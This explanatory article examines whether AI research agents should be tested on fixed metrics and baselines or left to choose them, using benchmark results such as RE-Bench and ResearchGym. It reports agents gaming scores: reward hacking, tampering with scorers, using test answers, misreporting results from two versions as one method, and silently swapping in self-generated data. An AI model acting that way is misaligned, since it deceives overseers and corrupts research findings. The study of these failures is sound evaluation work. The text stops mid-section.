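# Should AI research agents be graded on choosing metrics and baselines, or given them in advance?

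## How metrics and baselines decide what a research result means

An AI research agent is a language model that can use a computer to read files, write and run code, and work on a research problem for hours with little or no human help. Researchers often test these agents on machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, because the experiments run entirely on a computer and usually produce a numerical result. The test's designer must decide early whether to tell the agent which number to improve and which existing methods to beat, or to give it a broad question and let it work out what would count as an answer.

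A machine learning comparison starts from a question, such as whether a new method catches card fraud better than the methods banks already use. Researchers answer it with a dataset, here past payments that investigators have marked as fraudulent or legitimate. They train their methods on one portion and hold back the rest as a test set, because a method can memorise the examples it was trained on. They judge the result by a *metric*, a quantity such as accuracy (the share of cases a method gets right) or training time. They also compare the new method with a *baseline*, which is an existing or simple method.

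An agent does this work in code. It loads the data, trains a first model, checks its score, then changes something and runs it again, perhaps dozens of times, before submitting a model or a written report. *BAITBENCH* (2026) mentions open-source projects in which agents work to raise a validation score (a score on data set aside for checking progress) without human involvement. The task's instructions may provide the metric and baselines, or the agent may have to find them itself.

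### One test set and three methods

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 payments, of which 50 are fraudulent (the "positives") and the rest are honest (the "negatives"). A new method flags 30 payments, of which 20 are frauds and 10 are false alarms. A simple older method, with its settings tuned, flags 65, of which 35 are frauds and 30 are false alarms. A third method labels every payment negative.

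| Method | Frauds found (of 50) | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 20 | 10 | 96.0% | 0.50 |
| Tuned simple method | 35 | 30 | 95.5% | 0.61 |
| Always "negative" | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |

In the accuracy column, the new method scores 96.0% because it gets 20 frauds and 940 honest payments right, or 960 out of 1,000. The program that has learned nothing gets 950 right, so 96.0% is much less impressive than it sounds.

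F1 combines two other quantities. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are positive, and recall is the share of all positives that the method flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP stands for true positives (frauds caught), FP for false positives (false alarms) and FN for false negatives (frauds missed). The new method scores 40 / (40 + 10 + 30) = 0.50, and the tuned method scores 70 / (70 + 30 + 15) = 0.61. The formula doesn't count honest payments that a method correctly leaves alone, which is why the third program drops from 95% to zero.

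Whether the new method is better than the tuned one depends on the metric. Its accuracy is half a percentage point higher, or five payments in a thousand, but its F1 is 0.11 lower. If its inventor leaves the tuned method out of the table, the new method beats the only remaining baseline, the do-nothing program, on both metrics, and every number in the table is still correct. If the inventor instead drops the do-nothing program and reports only accuracy, readers see 96.0% against 95.5% and can't tell that both methods are within a point of a program that never flags anything.

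The right metric depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose that missing a fraud costs *c* times as much as raising a false alarm. Measured in units of one false alarm's cost, the new method's errors cost 30*c* + 10 and the tuned method's cost 15*c* + 30, so the tuned method is cheaper whenever *c* is above 4/3. Accuracy assumes that *c* is 1. A bank that loses the whole payment with each missed fraud, but only a few minutes of a clerk's time with each false alarm, should choose the tuned method. For a spam filter, the opposite choice may well be better, because a false alarm can hide a message that somebody needed.

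F1 is defined against one class, as *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) points out, so its value changes if the two classes are swapped. In the fraud example, the swap reverses the ranking. With honest payments as the positive class, the new method's F1 is 0.979 and the tuned method's is 0.976.

The fraud figures are invented, but the pattern occurs in practice. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) gives an example of 100 positives in 1,000 cases, where a classifier that finds half the positives and one that finds none both reach 90% accuracy. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared metrics on ten real classification datasets and found that models that looked strong on one metric often looked weak on another. On a credit-card dataset with high accuracy scores, the average Matthews correlation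 coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance, was only 0.39.

Human researchers do not always choose metrics carefully either. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) searched papers for their reasons for choosing a metric and found that most were weak or indirect. Specialists in image analysis considered the problem serious enough to form an international consortium and write a selection guide, *Metrics reloaded*. Users of the guide describe their research problem in a structured "fingerprint" before they select a metric.

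Working out what *c* is, or whether relative cost is the right thing to ask about, is part of *problem formulation*, which means turning a broad question into a specific comparison whose outcome would answer it. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, studied this process in applied data science projects and found that people reshape their goals along the way into something the data can answer. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) describes data scientists who replaced the outcome they meant to predict when no data existed for it. Formulation therefore continues during the work, and much of it is compromise.

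### Choosing after the results are in

The inventor of the new method is tempted to compute everything and report whatever looks best. This is *post-hoc selection*, and statisticians call the flexibility that allows it "researcher degrees of freedom". By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if data at least that extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Somebody who runs 20 independent tests on pure noise therefore has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one "significant" result.

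Choices that analysts don't notice making may be a bigger problem than deliberate fishing of this kind. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write a statistical test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the analyst's choices, such as which cases to exclude, what to measure, and which groups to compare. An analyst who fishes computes T for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken worry more about T(y; φ(y)), where the analyst runs a single test but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently.

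In the fraud example, someone who sees the new method raise only 10 false alarms might sincerely conclude that customers mind false alarms most, and report precision (0.67 against 0.54). If the method had instead caught 40 frauds but raised 60 false alarms, the same person might have decided that catching frauds matters most, and reported recall (0.80 against 0.70). The new method looks better in both cases, even though the person chose each metric for an honest reason.

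AI agents can take these forking paths too. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same data and the same question, for example whether immigration lowers public support for the welfare state. The agents differed only in a short paragraph of stated belief, which split them into two camps. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then picked one to report. The two camps got nearly identical results in the first round but had diverged by the end, partly because they explored different models and partly because they picked ones that suited their stated beliefs. On the immigration question, the gap between the camps was 72% of the gap that an earlier study had found between human research teams with opposing views. Reviewers who read the reports usually missed this. An AI reviewer found no major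 error in 137 of 160 analyses, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

In one check, Miao and colleagues fixed in advance the quantity that every agent had to estimate, and similar gaps remained. This matters especially for the design of tests, because fixing the metric alone still leaves agents free to make different choices in the rest of the analysis.

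*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gives some reason to think the effect is smaller than this suggests, or at least occurs at a different step. Its experimenters openly told two coding agents to select, among defensible analyses, the result closest to the hypothesis. The estimates hardly moved, but one agent's overall verdict flipped, so the change was mostly in how it drew a conclusion from the numbers. In both experiments, humans supplied the motive and the data were social or health data. The experiments show that agents can skew an analysis without visible error, but not how often they do so unprompted in a machine learning comparison.

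The standard remedy is *preregistration*, in which researchers deposit their question and analysis plan in a public registry before they see any outcomes. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues write in *The Preregistration Revolution* (2017) that the purpose is to separate predictions from explanations devised afterwards. Researchers can still explore their data, as long as readers can tell exploration from testing. A registered plan also lets readers see what a paper has omitted. Nosek and colleagues cite a sample of preregistered studies in which 70% of the published papers left out at least one outcome variable.

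That figure also shows how loosely a plan binds researchers. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* adds that researchers can lock themselves into a faulty plan, and that following it then does harm. Gelman and Loken recommend preregistration where new data are easy to get, but say it hardly seems possible for most of their own projects, because they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses before looking at the data. Computer experiments have a further problem. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) observes that once a language model is public, a researcher can run and revise an analysis on it as often as they like before filing a plan, so the plan proves very little. The same is true of a plan filed by an agent that has the test data in its working folder.

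### Letting a referee choose

Machine learning, by contrast, took much of this choice away from researchers. In the *common task method*, researchers across a field use the same dataset and metric. In *50 Years of Data Science*, Donoho (2017) lists three requirements: a public training dataset, a group of competitors who all try to predict the same thing, and a referee who runs each entry on test data that the competitors never see.

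The method grew out of distrust of researchers' claims. In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs judged that machine translation research was prone to "glamor and deceit", and his verdict nearly ended American funding for it. Two decades later Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, found a way to fund language research again without relying on researchers' own accounts of their results. He had a government institute curate shared speech data and graded his programme on recognition scores. The textbook chapter *Datasets* quotes a recollection that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Donoho even says that machine learning has succeeded essentially in those fields that applied the method systematically.

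Some organisers split their hidden data into two sets. For the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009, Netflix kept about three million ratings secret. It used half for a running leaderboard and the other half only to determine the winner, so that a team could not win by tuning its entry to the leaderboard. A *sealed target* is data or scores that stay hidden until the work can no longer change.

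If a referee had announced F1 in advance for the fraud data and put the tuned method on the leaderboard, nobody could have argued that the new method won. But the referee would also have decided how much a missed fraud matters, so the contest would not have tested whether the competitors could work that out themselves.

A fixed score also invites *gaming*, which means raising the score without doing better at what it is meant to measure. In November 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, described how evaluators had caught models editing the tests or the scoring code, or looking up answers online. It argued that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood of that intent. *BAITBENCH* measures gaming with three machine learning tasks, each with a planted shortcut. An agent that takes the shortcut gets a higher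 public score, but its performance on held-out data collapses.

Even an honest score may not support the conclusion people draw from it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) expresses the problem as M(F) ∧ A → I, where measurements M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with further assumptions A, which need evidence of their own. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced tests of language models and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence that their test was valid. It advises designers to define the ability they want to test and, if it has components, to measure each one separately. Research ability has components. A score for beating a given baseline on a given metric is good evidence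 of skill at that task, but treating it as evidence of research skill requires assuming either that choosing the metric and baseline is a minor part of research or that agents who are good at execution are also good at choosing.

### What a test of a research agent can fix

A test designer can fix three things independently: the question the agent should answer, the datasets, metrics and baselines that make up the comparison that would answer it, and the scoring rule that turns the agent's work into a grade. The scoring rule may be the metric itself, computed on hidden data, or a *rubric*, which is a written list of criteria applied by a person or another language model. In a *fixed-metric task*, the designer sets all three. In an *open-choice task*, the agent decides at least part of the comparison. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), for example, the agent gets a research question from a published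 study but not the study's experimental design.

Tasks that supply metrics and baselines and tasks that leave the choice to the agent can both be poorly written. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) reports that prompts naming a specific algorithm reduced the work to rote implementation, and that ambiguous prompts allowed several valid readings and made the results hard to evaluate.

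Some argue that designers should fix metrics and baselines in advance, because otherwise scores aren't comparable and the agent can pick ones that flatter its results. Others argue that agents should choose them, because choosing them well is a large part of research, and an agent tested without it is treated as, in the words of *InquiTree* (2026), "a technician rather than an autonomous investigator".

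Where a particular test stands in this dispute, and what it adds, comes down to four questions:

1. Who picks the metric?
2. Who picks the baselines?
3. How does the test score that choice, if it does so at all?
4. What do the results show about the dispute?

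## RE-Bench, AIRS-Bench and ResearchGym: everything fixed in advance

In RE-Bench, AIRS-Bench and ResearchGym, the designers pick both the metric and the baselines, so the agent makes no such choice to score. It takes longer to explain what the results show about the dispute, partly because the designers of all three tests made choices that affect who seems to win.

### What the agent receives

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published RE-Bench, a research engineering benchmark, in 2024. It has seven environments, each with a machine learning problem, a scoring function and a reference solution. In one environment, the agent has to make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing the resulting model. In another, it has to build a language model using only a small set of permitted operations. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours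 each.

RE-Bench scores are continuous, so someone has to decide what score counts as success. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set the pass mark at the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a web page that was online by July 2026, gives pass rates from METR's public logs, probably with the same pass mark. OpenAI's o3 passed 19% of the time, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. At 97%, this pass mark can no longer separate the strongest agents, though the underlying scores still might. The human average is also a chosen baseline, and using the best human run instead would probably give lower pass rates from the same logs.

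*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) takes 20 tasks from 17 machine learning papers and defines each by a problem, a dataset and a metric. In one task, the agent predicts how similar in meaning two sentences from the SICK dataset are, and the metric is Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. The agent gets a task description, the data without the test answers, the evaluation code, and 24 hours on one graphics processor, but no starter code. It submits a file of predictions, and a program compares their score with the baseline, which is the best published result. The agent isn't told what that result was or how it was reached.

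Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 agents in their February 2026 paper. Only a little over half of the runs produced a valid submission. The best agent averaged 0.40 on a scale where 1 means matching the published best, and at least one run beat the published best on 4 of the 20 tasks. Scores have since risen quickly. In August, *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reported an average of 0.684 for an agent running on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. The average rose to 0.729 when a second component, which could run small pilot experiments, helped choose which of the agent's ideas to run in full.

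*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is the closest of the three to the work behind a published paper. It uses five papers, chosen from 1,387 that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. It keeps each paper's datasets, evaluation code and baseline methods, and removes only the new method that the paper proposed. The agent therefore receives a working comparison, including a results table with a blank row for its own method. To check that the tasks were set up correctly, the designers put the missing methods back and got close to the published scores.

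Garikaparthi and colleagues (February 2026) ran their main agent, which used GPT-5, three times on each of the five tasks. It beat the strongest baseline in 1 of the 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. They also tested two commercial coding agents, using a score where 1 means matching the withheld method and a task without a valid result counts as 0. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 0.62, and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.24. Their developers have since replaced these models, so the low results are weak evidence about what agents can do now.

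Designers who want a program to do the scoring can only use research that already comes with a way to score it. Garikaparthi and colleagues left out papers of pure theory or analysis because judging success in them is subjective, and Lupidi and colleagues looked for datasets with training and test portions and a recent published record. These filters are reasonable, but they mean that somebody had already formulated every problem in the two tests well enough to publish it.

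### How the AIRS-Bench score depends on the worst agent

The 20 AIRS-Bench tasks use different metrics, so Lupidi and colleagues needed a way to average them. They convert each result into a normalised score:

NS = (φ(s) − φ(s_worst)) / (φ(s_best) − φ(s_worst)), with φ(s) = −log₁₀|s − s_opt|

Here s is the agent's result, s_worst is the worst valid result from any agent's run on the task, s_best is the best published result, and s_opt is the best value possible in principle, such as 1 for accuracy. The worst valid result scores 0, as does a run without a valid submission. The best published result scores 1, and an agent that beats it scores above 1.

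The logarithm is there because progress gets harder near the top. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 accuracy counts for as much as going from 0.99 to 0.999, since both cut the remaining error to a tenth. Subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing, so the formula can also be written in terms of errors, meaning distances from the optimum:

NS = log(worst error / agent's error) / log(worst error / published best's error)

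Suppose the optimum is 1, the published best is 0.95 and an agent gets 0.90. The agent's error is 0.10 and the published method's is 0.05. If the worst agent got 0.50, its error was 0.50. This agent's error is a fifth of that and the published method's is a tenth, so the score is log 5 / log 10, or 0.70. If the worst agent got 0.80 instead, its error was 0.20. The fractions are then a half and a quarter, and the score falls to log 2 / log 4, or 0.50, even though the agent's result and the published best are unchanged. Without the logarithm, the two scores would have been 0.89 and 0.67.

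This can even change which agent comes out ahead. Suppose two tasks each have an optimum of 1 and a published best of 0.95, and two agents tie because each one's score on the first task equals the other's score on the second. Adding a third, weaker agent to the test can then put one of them ahead.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average without C | Average with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
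| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.80 | – | 0 |

Agent C's poor result widens the scale on task 1, so A's lead there now counts for less than B's equally large lead on task 2. B wins by a tenth of a point, although A's and B's own results haven't changed.

The numbers in the table are invented, but the ranking of the real agents also depends on how one combines the results. Lupidi and colleagues report a normalised score, the share of valid submissions, and an Elo rating based on head-to-head wins, as in chess. A different agent comes first on each. The top three normalised scores are close (0.402, 0.400 and 0.391), so their order doesn't mean much. The rise from 0.40 in February to 0.73 in August can't be taken as an exact measure of progress either. Foster and colleagues define the zero point as the worst score across all agents, so the two averages are on the same scale only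 if "all agents" means the same set both times.

### Baselines that the designers chose

Setting the top of the scale also involves choices. Lupidi and colleagues took published records from public leaderboards, checked each number against the paper it came from, and replaced it when they found a better result. They say keeping track of the best published result has become harder than ever. Some of the records they chose look easy to beat.

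The best published result on the rideshare time-series forecasting task came from a general forecasting model that hadn't been fine-tuned on the rideshare data. The winning agent trained a fairly ordinary neural network on that data and lowered the error from 1.185 to 1.153. On a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the winning agent beat the record, set in 2020, by fine-tuning a newer model in the standard way. Both are real improvements on the stated baseline. A reviewer might still ask for a comparison with a stronger baseline, but in a fixed-metric task the designers are responsible for that choice.

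ResearchGym has a similar problem at the other end of its scale. Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's result by the withheld method's result, so a score of 0.9 seems close to matching that method. On the continual-learning task, in which a model has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones, Claude Code scored 0.985. The baseline it was given at the start scores about 0.988 on the same scale, so submitting that baseline unchanged would have done slightly better. Garikaparthi and colleagues warn that many scores above 0.9 are below the baseline.

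The one ResearchGym success illustrates even better how much the designers decide. The task was to explain the predictions of a time-series model, and it has two main metrics, CPD(A) and CPD(Z), for which higher is better. On CPD(A), the GPT-5 agent's best run scored 0.589 against the baseline's 0.448, a gain of 31%. On CPD(Z), it scored 0.525 against 0.573, a loss of 8%. The paper reports the average of the two changes, an improvement of 11.5%. If a new method had to beat the baseline on both metrics, the agent would have succeeded in none of its 15 attempts.

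In the cross-modal retrieval task, a system matches images to captions. The agent's best run scored 70.0 against the baseline's 69.9 at finding an image from its caption, but 58.95 against 60.65 at finding a caption from an image. The designers' rule averages the two scores, so the run counts as a failure. An agent that could choose its metric after seeing the results could have truthfully reported beating the baseline on two tasks instead of one. Fixing the rule in advance prevents this post-hoc selection, whether or not averaging was the best rule.

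### What a ready-made comparison does to the research

Fixing the comparison in advance lets a designer change one other thing and see its effect. Garikaparthi and colleagues used this to find out whether their agent lacked good ideas or failed to carry them out. They reran the tasks with a short description of the withheld method's central idea, but no code. If ideas were the problem, this should have helped a great deal. Average performance rose, and the agent got further on the task of splitting materials-science text into units for a language model, but the runs the paper describes in detail still scored below the baselines. In a reinforcement-learning task, the agent's written plan followed the hint faithfully, but the code meant to generate training data never produced any. They conclude that execution limited the agent more than ideas did. If the agent had to choose its own metrics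 and baselines, it would be much harder to tell a bad idea from a bad comparison.

Supplying baselines may also narrow what the agent tries. The task descriptions left the choice of method open and encouraged the agent to search the literature, yet in more than 20 runs on continual learning, every method followed the same template under a different name. Garikaparthi and colleagues suspect that the baseline code was often the reason, since agents settled on an approach early and had the provided code in front of them, but they did not test this by running the tasks without it. On the materials-science task, the agents always wrote text-matching rules, whereas the human researchers had collected thousands of documents and built a new dataset.

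Agents on fixed-metric tasks still have to make comparisons, and in ResearchGym's logs they often did this badly. They changed several things at once, altered the evaluation setup between experiments, or committed to a method without first checking that they could reproduce the baseline. These mistakes don't directly affect the score, so an agent that compares carelessly and gets lucky receives the same score as one that compares well.

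Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, ran a stronger agent on AIRS-Bench and got errors 29% and 26% lower than the published best on two molecular-property tasks. They describe the techniques behind these results as typical of "Kaggle-style" optimisation, named after the data-science contest website, and not as fundamental breakthroughs. Combining several good models is sensible when only the error counts, but a researcher who wanted to know why one design works better than another would usually want a simpler experiment.

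Kwa and colleagues offer some evidence that clearly specified tasks in general overstate agents' abilities. They rated tasks from RE-Bench and HCAST, METR's broader suite of software tasks, on 16 factors that make real work messier, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. The gap is therefore a reason to expect open-ended ability to arrive later than fixed-metric scores suggest, but it doesn't suggest that progress will stall. The study tested models from 2025 and earlier.

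### Are fixed scores hard to game?

Agents cheated on RE-Bench even though fixing the metric is supposed to leave them less room to mislead, and METR had taken care to make the tasks robust to cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3 and other models exploited flaws in the scoring or the setup to get impossibly high scores. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did this in every run. METR detected this behavior in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, and the rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times as high. One possible reason is that agents on RE-Bench could read the whole scoring function. RE-Bench tasks are also harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

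Misunderstanding the task seems unlikely to explain much of this. METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan was in line with the user's intention, and the answer was no every time. Adding instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. Although the human experts had a financial incentive to score well, METR knew of only one case of a person doing something similar.

Hiding how a score is computed doesn't remove an agent's incentive to game it. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an investigation of agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents' most common motive was to learn how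 the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. These agents were working on hacking tasks, and agents on machine learning tasks may well behave differently.

AIRS-Bench has had less dramatic problems. The agent that Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested in March 2026 beat the published best on 11 of the 20 tasks, but when they read through all the solutions by hand, they found only 6 of the 11 clean. In the worst case, the agent had used the test's own answers to get a perfect 1.0 on a set of questions about company finances, where the published best was 0.78. The AIRS-Bench formula makes the normalised score infinite when the error is zero. In the mildest cases, the agent had picked pretrained models that could already do something very close to the task. AIRS-Bench permits pretrained models, so it is debatable whether this counts as gaming. A designer who wanted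 to test invention would say it does, even though the result would suit a company that just needed a working classifier.

A result can mislead because someone tampered with it or because someone chose a flattering measure. In the fraud example, a tamperer would make the new method appear to have caught 40 frauds when it caught 20. Someone choosing a flattering measure would report the 96.0% accuracy and leave out the F1 of 0.50. Recomputing the accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the figure is correct.

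Fixing the metric and baselines prevents the agent from choosing flattering ones, but it does nothing against tampering. It may even make tampering more attractive, since a single number known in advance is a clear target, although METR's comparison of RE-Bench with HCAST is only suggestive on this point. Evaluators can counter tampering by keeping the scoring out of the agent's reach and having someone look at the solutions. METR checks for runs in which the agent gamed the score and excludes them from the abilities it reports, but says it may miss some.

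Fixing choices in advance also prevents flattering results only for the choices the designers fixed. In one ResearchGym run on the retrieval task, Claude Code had two versions of its method. One found the right caption for an image 79.0% of the time but the right image for a caption only 0.1% of the time. The other found the right image 79.26% of the time but the right caption only 0.1% of the time. The agent reported 79.0% and 79.26% as the results of a single method. The designers had fixed the dataset, both metrics and the baselines, but the agent could still choose which version each number came from. Garikaparthi and colleagues noticed this during verification and threw the results out. A test that computes every metric from one submitted system would have prevented it.

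Agents can mislead themselves in the same way without trying to cheat. On most fixed-metric tasks, the designers fix only the final measurement. The agent sets up its own checks, usually by holding back some of the training data, and keeps whichever solution scores best on them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared this with a stricter arrangement on 30 Kaggle competitions, in which they split the data once, hid the answers from the agent, and had a separate program score every attempt. After 72 hours, the agent with the fixed checks ranked on average at the 76th percentile of human competitors. The agent that checked its own work ranked at the 56th and had not improved since the 24-hour mark. They attributed this mainly to noise, because a lucky split of the data or a bug in the agent's evaluation code could make a poor solution look like the best so far, and the agent would then spend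 hours building on it.

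## What two AI scientist systems did when they could choose

A fixed-metric test can't show how an agent would make choices that the test's designers have already made. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave some of those choices to two AI scientist systems, programs that take a research task and return a finished paper. Agent Laboratory works through the usual steps of a project in order, from literature review to report. The AI Scientist v2 explores a branching tree of experiments. Before the study, it had produced work that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference.

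The systems could only pick datasets and metrics from lists that Luo and colleagues had written. The baselines were "state-of-the-art" scores that the researchers had made up. The researchers changed one thing at a time, such as the order of a list, and checked whether the systems' choices changed with it, without grading those choices as good or bad. This is a good way to find bias, but it can't establish whether a system would choose well on a real problem.

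Every experiment used an invented task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule labels the row "accept" or "reject". The rule combines several conditions, for example that the row contains exactly three triangles, that its fourth symbol is red, and that it has an even number of squares. The system gets labelled rows and has to design and train a model that labels new ones.

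Real datasets would have made the results hard to interpret. A language model may have seen the answers during training, and a system may pick a famous dataset because it is widely used, not because it is easy. Real metrics are also rarely equally good, so a preference for one of them may be correct. The invented task avoids these problems, but it also removes most of what a researcher would base a choice on. Sorting rows of coloured symbols has no practical use, so no kind of error matters more than another.

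### Choosing datasets

Luo and colleagues built 20 datasets, each slightly harder than the last because it had a more complex rule, more kinds of symbol or longer rows. They gave the datasets random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run, and asked the systems to choose four. Besides the names, the systems saw only an invented best score for each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets.

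Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. Random selection would do that about once in 4,845 tries. The rate was similar (79.6% of 927 runs) when the researchers removed the best scores from the instructions. Because they had shuffled the list, the first four were easy in some runs and hard in others, so Agent Laboratory did not favour easy datasets. A test only for cherry-picking would have passed it without detecting that it usually took the first datasets listed.

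The AI Scientist v2 did respond to the scores. The table gives the share of its choices in each of five difficulty tiers.

| Difficulty | Best scores shown | Best scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Hardest | 15.9% | 23.3% |

When the scores were hidden, the system saw only random dataset names and chose roughly evenly among them. The scores therefore caused the shift towards easy datasets, but it is less clear that the shift was self-serving. The system chose its datasets while writing up its research idea, before it had run anything, so it can't have been selecting among results. The instructions also asked for improvements over the baseline score, which was high for easy datasets, so a system trying to beat the baseline might have done better to choose datasets with low scores.

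The instructions also required a justification of how the datasets "align with your algorithm's strengths", which comes close to encouraging favourable picks. But the stated goal was strong performance across different rule complexities, symbol sets and row lengths, so the sensible response was probably to pick four datasets spread across the range of scores. Whatever the motive, drawing nearly half the choices from the easiest tier is a poor way to meet that goal.

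The AI Scientist v2 usually made no explicit choice of datasets, although the instructions asked for four. Only 350 of its 1,000 research ideas named any when it could see the scores, and 308 did when it couldn't. When an idea named none, the system sometimes made up its own data. Anyone who grades choices has to decide how to score an agent that doesn't make one.

The systems sometimes changed the dataset even when the instructions had fixed it. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues checked whether the systems peeked at test answers by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a model that didn't peek could not be expected to score above about 80% or 70%. They found no peeking. But The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in 5 of 20 runs, scoring 100% in three of them, because it had used only part of the data or generated its own. Agent Laboratory did something similar in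 two of its 20 runs. It wrote in its logs that it had generated data to speed up prototyping, but it didn't mention the change in either paper.

So writing a dataset or metric into the instructions doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. In AIRS-Bench, a separate program does the scoring, so an agent would gain nothing by testing itself on easier data. A test that takes its numbers from the agent's own paper doesn't have this protection, even if its instructions are just as strict.

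### Choosing metrics

For the metric experiment, Luo and colleagues needed two metrics that were equally good but could be made to disagree. They used two weighted versions of accuracy:

SWA = Σ (shapesᵢ × correctᵢ) / Σ shapesᵢ

CWA = Σ (coloursᵢ × correctᵢ) / Σ coloursᵢ

Here shapesᵢ is the number of different shapes in row *i*, coloursᵢ is the number of different colours, and correctᵢ is 1 if the model labels the row correctly and 0 otherwise. Shape-weighted accuracy (SWA) gives more credit for rows with many shapes, and colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) for rows with many colours. Suppose a test has two rows, one with four shapes in a single colour and one with a single shape in four colours. A model that gets only the four-shape row right has an SWA of 4/5 and a CWA of 1/5.

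To make the two metrics give different scores, the researchers flipped the test labels of 30% of the rows that contained all four shapes. These rows carry the most weight in SWA, so SWA fell further than CWA. A simple model they trained as a check scored 68.0% on SWA and 71.5% on CWA. When they flipped labels on rows with all four colours instead, the model scored 66.6% on SWA and 61.6% on CWA. A system that chose the metric with the higher score would report CWA in the shape condition and SWA in the colour condition.

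They also varied which metric the instructions mentioned first, and ran each combination ten times per system.

| Listed first | Flattering metric | Agent Laboratory reported | The AI Scientist v2 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWA | CWA | SWA only: 10 | SWA only: 2, both: 5, neither: 3 |
| SWA | SWA | SWA only: 10 | both: 4, neither: 6 |
| CWA | CWA | both: 10 | both: 6, neither: 4 |
| CWA | SWA | SWA only: 3, both: 7 | both: 7, neither: 3 |

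When SWA came first, Agent Laboratory reported only SWA in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it made the results look worse. When CWA came first, it usually reported both. According to its logs, it chose the metric in the SWA-first runs while planning, before it had results to compare. The only possible sign that it chose a metric to make its results look better is the three runs in the bottom row, which are too few to support a conclusion.

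The AI Scientist v2 used neither CWA nor SWA in 16 of its 40 runs, reporting F1, training loss or a measure of its own instead. Luo and colleagues count this as a departure from the requirements, but their instructions were ambiguous. They first asked for "evaluation metrics like" CWA and SWA, which could mean that the two were only examples, and later for results on "the provided metrics". The experiment compares only SWA with CWA, so it also can't show whether the substitutes made the results look better.

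Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately misused metrics, but arbitrary choices are still a problem for test designers. A grader who wanted both metrics reported would have failed Agent Laboratory on one version of the instructions and mostly passed it on the other, though the two differ only in word order. If an open-choice task is run only once, with one wording, the result may therefore depend as much on the wording as on the agent. Shuffling the options and averaging over several runs would help.

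Newer agents still seem to make unstable choices, at least when they pick training data. *DataSense-Bench* (2026) asked frontier agents to pick the data that would most improve a model before seeing any outcome. Their reasons were plausible and specific to the data, but the same agent used substantially different selection rules in three independent runs. On one task, all six agents' first choices beat random selection by 0.35 to 1.78 percentage points.

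### Choosing which result to report

Both systems produce several candidate experiments and use an internal scoring step, which Luo and colleagues call a reward function, to choose which one to develop or report. Researchers normally make this choice using training and validation data and look at the test score once, at the end. In these two systems, the scoring step had access to the test scores.

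To measure how much this mattered, the researchers took 20 projects and picked five candidates from each whose ranking on training and validation data matched their ranking on test data. Then they made a second version of each project, changing only the order of the test scores, which they reversed so that the candidate that had trained best now had the worst test score. They ran the scoring step ten times on each version of each project, which gave 200 trials per condition.

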